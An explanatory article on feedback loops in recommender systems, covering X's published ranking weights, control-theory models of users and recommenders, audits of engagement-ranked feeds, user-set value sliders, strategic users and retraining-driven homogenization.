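# Feedback loops in recommender systems and how to steer them toward social goods

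## What a recommender system is and where its feedback loops lie

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, films or products, for each user. Early recommender systems, in the 1990s, helped people cope with the large number of articles, songs and videos they received through email lists. YouTube, Netflix and TikTok now depend on recommender systems. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) claims that recommended items make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on modern platforms, but gives no figure.

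A recommender also records how people react to its selections, and engineers use that record to train its next version. The system's output therefore changes its later input, which engineers call a feedback loop. Control theory, the mathematics of how to steer a system that reacts to being steered, has a well-developed language for describing such loops.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

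The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which makes the feed a useful example. X (2026) describes the pipeline in a document released with the code. The system first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, among other actions. A formula combines those probabilities into one score, the system keeps the highest-scoring posts, and a last filter removes spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the code, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows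 the user 35.

The search among strangers' posts rests on a piece of geometry that became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings that opened in 2006. Each user u gets a list of numbers p_u, and each item i gets a list q_i of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted score is the inner product of the two lists:

s(u,i) = p_u · q_i

We compute it by multiplying the two lists' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. For example, each list could have two numbers, the first running from horror (−1) to romance (+1) and the second from comedy (−1) to drama (+1). Alice, who likes romance a lot and drama somewhat, has the list (0.9, 0.5). If *Titanic* has the list (0.8, 0.7), her score for it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.07. *Scary Movie*, a horror comedy at (−0.7, −0.8), gets −1.03, and a romantic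 comedy at (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.42.

Nobody labels the axes in a real system. Training adjusts the numbers until the products match the recorded reactions, and an axis may not correspond to anything a person could name. Many current systems, including X's, compute the lists of numbers with two neural networks, one for users and one for items.

The scoring formula that comes after the predictions is simpler still:

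score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report to the moderators. In an example with two invented posts, a photograph of a sunset and a complaint about parking, the like weight stays at 0.5 and only the reply weight changes.

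| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Parking | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The complaint ranks first when the reply weight is 5, but the sunset ranks first when it is 2. The order changes at 3.5. Operators change such weights in practice. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from a research centre at New York University, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts in the formula that Twitter released in 2023. In the 2026 version, it counted as much as five.

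Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will do something. X's engineers added a comment to the code to explain this, because some readers had wrongly concluded from the large negative numbers that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to noticeably affect the score. If the parking complaint had a 0.0002 chance of being reported, it would lose about 0.047 points and rank below the sunset again, even with a reply weight of 5.

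X then adjusts the sums. For instance, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen.

The system logs what the user does with each feed, and the log affects later feeds in two ways. The faster one needs no retraining. X's network takes the user's recent engagement history as an input, so a like in the morning can change its predictions that afternoon. The slower one is retraining, in which engineers refit the model to new logs from many users. Both make it hard to infer from a post's score how many people it will reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that their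 reach might have grown by less than two times or by more than four, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm.

### State, input and output

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose writing the whole arrangement down as a coupled dynamical system, meaning several systems that change over time and feed into one another. Each has a state x, which is whatever it carries over from one moment to the next. Each also receives an input and produces an output y. For a user who receives the recommendation r(t) at time t, two equations describe what happens:

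x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

The function f gives the user's next state, and g gives the behaviour the platform can observe. A user's state might be tastes, opinions or attention span, and the output is clicks or watch time. The recommender has equations of the same form. Its state is its current estimates about users and items, its input is everybody's behaviour and newly uploaded items, and its output is the recommendations. A creator's state is the decision about what to make and whether to stay on the platform, the input is the exposure or engagement the recommender brings, and the output is the content. The full equations also contain a disturbance term for outside events, such as an election or a holiday.

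The paper's example is a bored viewer. The state x is attention span, r is the quality of the recommended video, and watch time is the product of the two. Attention halves at every step and good videos replenish it, so x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + r(t). If quality stays at 1, attention settles at 2 and the viewer watches for 2 units of time. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 0.5 × 2 = 1. Attention then falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and on towards 1, which brings watch time down to 0.5, a quarter of the original. A measurement taken right after the drop in quality would miss a third of the eventual loss in watch time.

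A feedback loop exists even if users' tastes never change, because the recommender's estimate of those tastes determines what users see and therefore what data it collects next. Dean and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an interaction model, which requires the user's own state to respond to recommendations. The distinction matters in practice because better estimation can correct a wrong estimate of a user's tastes but cannot undo a real change in them.

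### Four loops at different speeds

| Loop | What changes | How the change comes back | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reactions | Clicks, skips, mood, boredom | New entries in the user's history | Seconds to days |
| Retraining | The model's estimates | New recommendations, which produce the next batch of data | Hours to weeks |
| Creators' adaptation | Topics, formats, the decision to keep posting | A different pool of candidates | Weeks to months |
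| Operators' decisions | Goals, weights, filters | Different scores for the same posts | Months |

These timescales are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the rows overlap. Lasting changes in what a user likes or believes are slow. De Pasquale and colleagues put them at weeks or months, like creators' decisions to quit, whereas the recommender has to deliver a feed within seconds or minutes. Operators can also change a single weight much faster than they can rethink a goal. Because these processes run at such different speeds, a two-week test of a ranking change captures users' immediate reactions and perhaps a few rounds of retraining, but ends before most creators have worked out what the new ranking rewards.

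Loops also differ in direction. Suppose one video is 10 clicks ahead of an equally good rival, and each round the loop adds b times the current lead. If b is 0.1, because more clicks raise a video's position and a higher position leads to more clicks, the feedback is self-reinforcing and the lead grows to about 26 after ten rounds. If b is −0.1, perhaps because viewers tire of what they have seen too often, the feedback is self-correcting and the lead shrinks to about 3.5. Self-reinforcing growth eventually stops because attention is finite, but the resulting equilibrium can be very lopsided. Self-correcting feedback can overshoot. If b is −1.5, a lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 5. If b is −2.5, it becomes a deficit of 15, and the swings keep growing each round.

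Control engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but neither term means that a loop is good or bad. In recommender systems, "positive feedback" can also mean a like. Research on machine learning tends to treat feedback loops as a defect, but *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that dynamical systems theory does not, because a system with a loop can behave better than the same system without one. A thermostat is the standard example. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a harmful loop in recommender systems. If the model predicts poorly for some group of users, they get less relevant recommendations, engage less and generate less data, so the model continues to predict poorly for them.

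### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and polarization

Public debate about these loops leans on three terms that people often use as if they were interchangeable.

A filter bubble is a narrowing of a user's feed caused by personalised selection. To find one, a researcher would compare the feed with what the same user would have received without personalisation. An echo chamber is a setting in which a user's views are reinforced because mostly like-minded views reach them. It does not need an algorithm. For example, someone who follows only accounts from their own party and reads them in chronological order is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. Personalisation can also create a filter bubble without a political echo chamber, such as by narrowing a feed to football clips.

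Polarization is a property of a population. Opinion polarization means that views on some question have moved apart. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Surveys often measure this warmth on a scale from 0 to 100, so a person who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. The gap can widen even when opinions on policy don't change.

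In the popular account, filter bubbles lead to echo chambers, which lead to polarization. Each step is an empirical claim that could be false. The first is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues make this assumption in their opinion model but concede that people also engage with posts they find offensive or enraging. A recommender trained on that behaviour might fill a feed with posts that show the other side at its worst. The user would then see plenty of opposing material and might well like the other side less as a result.

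### Steering, and the limits of prediction

Steering a recommender means choosing its recommendations, or the weights and rules behind them, to move the whole system toward a state the operator wants, taking into account how users and creators will react. To do this, the operator needs a steering objective, a quantity that covers effects beyond engagement.

The sunset and the parking complaint changed places even though every predicted probability stayed the same, so predicting clicks more accurately could not have determined which order was right. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people want from a feed.

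Even perfectly accurate predictions can lead to unequal exposure. Suppose two videos have true click probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50 for every user, and 60% of users look at the first position while 30% look at the second. A perfect predictor ranks the first video higher for everyone, so that video gets twice the exposure for an advantage of one percentage point. De Pasquale and colleagues make the general point that ranking itself causes this inequality, so removing prediction errors does not eliminate it.

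A deeper problem is that a click prediction describes the user as they are now. Suppose, for illustration, that a user would click on a political quarrel with probability 0.50 and on a woodworking video with probability 0.45. A recommender that ranks by perfect click predictions puts the quarrel first. If every ten quarrels shown raise the first probability by 0.02 and lower the second by the same amount, the probabilities after a hundred quarrels are 0.70 and 0.25. If woodworking videos have the opposite effect, showing a hundred of them instead would lead to 0.30 and 0.65. The predictions could be exactly right throughout in either case, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

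Standard designs don't account for this choice because, as Dean and colleagues observe, they treat both users' preferences and the available content as fixed. Reinforcement learning, which trains software to collect reward over a sequence of decisions, is a possible remedy, but it usually relies on simulated users, and most of the simulators ignore creators' reactions. Even when a simulator lets users change, a system that optimises hard for a reward such as watch time can shift people's tastes toward whatever is easiest to satisfy.

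## What clicks, replies and settings tell a recommender about what people want

Training a recommender on engagement only makes sense if people engage with what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, meaning that a person's choices show what they prefer. An operator can also ask people what they want, and economists call the answers stated preferences. The two often differ. Someone who spends forty minutes watching videos of strangers arguing may say afterwards that they would rather have gone to bed, and the operator has to decide which to believe.

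### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips might love chips, or might hope the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who always refills it makes the second kind of guest worse off.

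In the model, a user looks at items one after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. While it is interested, it gets an average value of v̄ from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Looking at an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

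A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives the expected length of a session, T, and the reflective self's expected net benefit, S:

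T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

The table below works this out for W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
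| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so an operator can't distinguish them by that measure alone. An operator who tested either change would see sessions lengthen by 20% and would probably launch it, although the user's benefit rises by 20% in one case and falls by 40% in the other.

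The last row is what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Sessions are longest, at 7.5 items, when p is about 0.71, and the net benefit there is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero net benefit. If the operator then raises moreishness one more step, the user quits, even though engagement rose in every earlier test. Counting return visits would give the operator little warning, because a user in this model returns as reliably for a benefit of 0.17 as for one of 2.5.

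Making content less moreish does not always help users, because the things that hook people are often things they also value. Suppose the average value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.8p, and q stays at 0.8. The net benefit then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 6 items. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 11 items. An operator who pursued engagement would help users at first and then start to harm them, and a graph of session length would show nothing unusual at the turning point.

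Designers can mistake what people do for what they want even without a profit motive. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds would make this mistake if the plug-in learned only from behaviour. The effect of a feature like autoplay is also hard to judge in isolation, because it depends on whether people are glad to have watched the content or just find it hard to stop watching.

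The model makes the simplifying assumptions that every item comes from the same distribution, that the platform doesn't update its choices during a session, and that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. Its most important assumption is that the reflective self's judgement is what the user really wants. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment with two recommendation algorithms, one that predicted what people actually wanted to read and one that predicted what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they also felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or to use it again. This supports the idea of a split within the user, but it also shows that giving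 in to an impulse can bring real enjoyment, to which the model assigns no value in the second phase of a session. How much that enjoyment should count depends on how welfare is defined.

### What Twitter's ranking added to people's own choices

The model shows that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this difference on Twitter, a few months before it became X.

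In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. They said which emotions the tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether it expressed hostility toward a political out-group, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other one.

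The chronological feed is a useful baseline because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The researchers could compare it with the ranked feed to estimate how much the ranking added beyond users' choices of whom to follow.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
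| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

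A standard deviation measures how much an outcome typically varies, in this case among chronological tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.06 would correspond to 52%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Overall, people liked the tweets the ranking selected very slightly more than the chronological ones. But they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen anyway. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so an operator who looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

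Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The researchers then built a third feed out of the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and participants felt happier.

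Giving people the political feed they ask for may well give them one that favors their own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of the engagement feed.

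A small change to the rule avoided much of this. The researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score according to whether they expressed hostility toward an out-group, instead of at random. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so the tie-break has a lot of influence. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Both versions were limited to about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might be happy to read polite posts from political opponents if the pool contained more of them.

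The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show what would happen after six months of a different ranking, when authors had adjusted to it. Past rankings also affect the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more Democratic (56% compared with 43%). They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the content of the tweets, so the participants' biases probably don't explain the differences in anger and hostility.

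### Replies as a misleading signal

Researchers can find out what people want by asking them about individual tweets or about their values in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism.

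In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the group would resemble the US population. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted into the For You feed.

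They used a rank correlation to compare this with people's own values. It is +1 if ranking the values by how strongly a person holds them gives the same order as ranking them by how much they appear or get promoted. It is −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Compared with a person's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | no difference between parties | no difference between parties |
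| Values promoted by the ranking | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values promoted, replication study | not given here | −0.199 | 0.037 |

People follow accounts that share their values, but the ranking then leans mildly against those values. In both studies, the correlation between people's values and those the ranking promotes is close to zero for Republicans and clearly negative for Democrats. Participants noticed the difference between the parties but underestimated the mismatch. Their answers about which values they thought the algorithm promoted implied a correlation of 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans.

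The values the ranking promoted most belong to the group Schwartz calls conservation, which covers tradition, security and obedience to rules. The ranking demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. These estimates pool posts from many users, so an individual Democrat's feed could fit her values much better or worse than the average suggests.

To find out where the tendency came from, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds.

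| Correlation between a person's values and the posts they engaged with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People tended to like and repost content that matched their values, but they showed little such preference when replying. Democrats even replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. One explanation is that people reply to object. If the system treats an objection as interest, it will show them more posts they object to.

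Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but their weight could still make this loop strong. According to the paper, Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, the roughly 7 replies among 100 reactions would count for about 180 likes, about twice as much as the other 93 reactions if those were all likes. X's 2026 weights count a reply as ten likes, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

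The evidence for the loop is thin. The data on personal engagement consist of 961 events from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Nobody tested whether changing the weight of replies improved the feeds, and the researchers call for a causal test with more data. The results also have another possible explanation. The posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Even if no Democrat replied in anger, a ranking that promoted popular posts would therefore suit Democrats less well.

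*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), goes beyond the data in saying that disagreeable posts draw more engagement than agreeable ones. Likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, correlate in the opposite direction.

People's values in life also differ from what they want from a feed. Someone can care deeply about nature and open X to read about football. This may partly explain why participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, while the values audit found a negative correlation.

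### Feeds that people set themselves

The simplest control is the choice between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. This doesn't fit well with the assumption that heavy users are trapped by a feed they dislike. However, people who dislike ranked feeds may use social media less and so be missing from the group of heavy users. People may also grow to like what they use, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

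Buttons such as "not interested" or "show less" collect stated preferences about single items. Their main weakness as training data is that people rarely press them, so a model has few examples to learn from. If X's model predicts a 0.001 probability that someone will tap "not interested" on a post, the post loses only 0.043 points, even with the published weight of −43.2, whereas a 0.2 probability of a like adds 0.1. A tap is also ambiguous. Someone who presses the button under a video of a cycling race may be tired of cycling, or may just not want to know who won.

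Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to make their recommendations match their stated preferences, even with controls. One reason is that many people don't know how their actions affect the feed. Some can't find the controls at all because platforms tend to hide them in the settings, as a participant in a study of young adults complained.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried a more ambitious control. They gave people a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, running from −1 (show me less) to +1 (show me more). GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. A post's score was the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by the position of its slider:

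score = Σ (slider position × strength of the value in the post)

For example, a user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A nurse's post thanking her colleagues, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, would score 6. A boast about a promotion, rated 6 for achievement and 3 for power, would score 0. Tied posts stayed in the order X had given them.

GPT-4o's ratings were reasonably good. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, they differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by a mean of 1.07.

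In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out the feed ranked for caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others).

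The second experiment let 250 people move the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Moving even more sliders did not reduce the rate much further. Some participants with access to all 19 felt overwhelmed, while others complained that a limit of two or five was too strict.

Most people set the sliders in line with the values they had reported, but only loosely (the average correlation was 0.39). This is further evidence that a questionnaire about people's values is a poor substitute for asking what they want in their feed.

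The order of the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (average rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see, but it is weak evidence, because a random shuffle would also produce a correlation of about zero. Both experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed that matched their settings, which is much easier to achieve than making them better off or keeping them using the sliders for a month. X's engagement ranking had also already selected all the posts, so the sliders could only reorder that selection.

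Sliders can't express conditions either. A user might want posts about caring and the security of society only when the subject is politics. The paper suggests letting people describe such preferences in plain language, but doesn't settle how an interface should help them work out what to ask for.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares how 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 reacted to posts with what they wanted in an ideal feed. The participants spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted each kind in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with such posts.

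This doesn't tell us how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out people who didn't show one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. It counted anyone who had engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Even a person who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin.

In interviews, Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a news feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds had about as much political variety as a feed ranked by the posts' original engagement. When Twitter users rated tweets for themselves, the resulting feeds were one-sided. But the tasks were quite different, since the interview participants were designing for somebody else and were given a politically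 mixed set of 15 posts. People may support balance as a principle for other people's feeds and still reject the other side's posts in their own. A few participants didn't aim for balance or quality, including one who said that if he were a company, his goal would be to keep people on the site.

### Users who train the algorithm

Many people like or skip an item partly because of what they expect the system to show them next. One of Kim's participants recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them. After an experience like that, a person might stop liking such posts even when they find them funny. Researchers call people who do this strategic users, as in Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata's *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023).

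Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to study this behaviour. Their model assumes that users consider both the content and the effect on later recommendations when choosing how to engage. The experiment varied what participants knew about the player's algorithm and what they stood to gain from influencing it. The researchers concluded that strategic behaviour is common and that platforms can't ignore it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they also behaved this way outside the experiment. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them later. The survey may overstate how widespread this is, since the participants had just used a recommender while thinking about how it worked.

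Strategic behaviour makes old data misleading when the algorithm changes. Suppose Marta mainly likes jazz but would get 3 units of enjoyment from a particular pop song. She believes that if she plays it to the end, the service will replace five jazz recommendations with pop, and that each replacement will reduce her enjoyment by 1 unit. Playing the song is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to her, so she skips it. A model trained on the log then predicts that she dislikes the song.

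Now the engineers change the service so that one play leads to only one replacement. Playing the song is then worth 3 − 1 = 2, so Marta would play it, even though her taste in music hasn't changed.

Reasoning like Marta's can also distort estimates for a whole population. If 100 listeners would all enjoy the song, but 40 of them reason as she does, the old log contains 60 plays and 40 skips. Engineers who used this log to predict plays under the new algorithm would expect 60, but there would be 100 once everybody understood the change. Collecting more data under the old algorithm would not help, because the play rate would still be 60% with a million more listeners like these.

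In the notation of the coupled dynamical system, a user's behaviour was y = g(x, r), where x is the user's state and r is the recommendation. For strategic users we have to add what they believe about the algorithm, which we can call b:

y = g(x, r, b)

The old log records how people behave under one set of beliefs. The engineers can't use it to predict what happens when those beliefs change unless they also have a model of how people reason about the system or data from people with different beliefs.

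Explicit controls could reduce the problem. If Marta could limit how much pop the service recommended and trusted it to respect that limit, she could play the song without worrying about how it would affect her recommendations, and her plays would again be evidence of what she enjoys.

Testing the new algorithm on real users also helps, but only as they learn how it behaves. On the first day of the test, Marta still believes that playing one pop song will lead the service to recommend five more, so she keeps skipping pop songs. To discover that the service has changed, she would have to play one and see what follows, which she has been avoiding.

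## What happens when a recommender learns from data it helped to create

Marta's taste in music never changed, but her listening log depended on what she expected the algorithm to do. Even users who never think about the algorithm can only react to what it shows them. To isolate this effect, suppose that tastes are fixed, nobody behaves strategically and engineers only retrain the model between rounds.

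### How a good video disappears from a feed

A hypothetical feed has three positions. Of every 1,000 viewers, 600 look at the first position, 300 at the second and 100 at the third. A woodworking video appeals to 25% of the people who look at it. Every other video, including a football clip, appeals to 20%. After each round of 1,000 viewers, engineers retrain a crude model that estimates a video's appeal by dividing its clicks by 1,000, regardless of how many people looked at it.

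A small trial before launch happens to favour the football clip, so it starts in first place and the woodworking video starts in second. One newly uploaded video joins the pool before the second round and another before the third. Each has a default estimate of 0.10.

| Round | Position of the woodworking video | People who look | Clicks | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 300 | 75 | 0.075 |
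| 2 | Third | 100 | 25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | Not shown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The football clip gets 120 clicks in every round, and its estimate stays at 0.12. After three rounds, it has 360 clicks and the woodworking video has 100, even though the woodworking video is the best in the pool.

In the first two rounds, position bias arises because the model treats the extra attention that a high position brings as a sign of appeal. In the third round, exposure bias arises because nobody clicked on a video that nobody saw, but the log looks the same as if people had seen it and lost interest. Over many rounds, the result is popularity bias, which reinforces itself as the items with the most clicks keep getting the most exposure.

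The log also gives misleading results when engineers use it to test a new recommender. One that put the woodworking video first would seem to do badly, because the log holds so few clicks on that video. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warn that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that a test on a fixed log also can't show how a bias grows from one round to the next.

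### Does retraining make people's choices more alike?

Chaney and colleagues simulated how retraining affects a whole community. They created 100 users with fixed tastes, added ten new items at every step and had each user choose one item per step. Users had a good idea of what they would enjoy, but an item's rank also influenced them. They picked the tenth-ranked item over the first-ranked one only if it appealed to them more than six times as much.

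The simulation compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by each user's true tastes. To measure how alike two users' choices were, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had four in common, their overlap would be 4/16 = 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

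When each recommender was trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, the overlap kept rising with no corresponding gain in what users got out of their choices, an effect called homogenization. Across the whole community, this effect was strongest when the recommender simply promoted popular items.

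Users who benefited less than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues conclude that homogenization can push some people into worse choices. They may be right, but the correlation could also arise without homogenization causing the loss of benefit. A model that describes someone with unusual tastes badly could both give them poor recommendations and steer them toward whatever their supposed neighbours like.

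*T-RECS* (2021), a paper that introduces a software tool for such simulations, repeated the experiment with 400 trials per recommender instead of ten. Retraining again produced much more homogenization than a single round of training, though the numbers did not match exactly. The replication was not fully independent, because the original description left several details open and the team tried many versions before choosing the one whose results most resembled the original.

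In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 94,157 real film ratings by 1,000 users of the website MovieLens. They then recommended films to simulated users, added the results to the data and retrained the model. They measured diversity as the average distance between films, using 1,128 tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". Diversity fell from 6.75 to 6.30 within ten rounds. They emphasise that this drop is seven times the statistical uncertainty, but it is only about 7% of the starting value.

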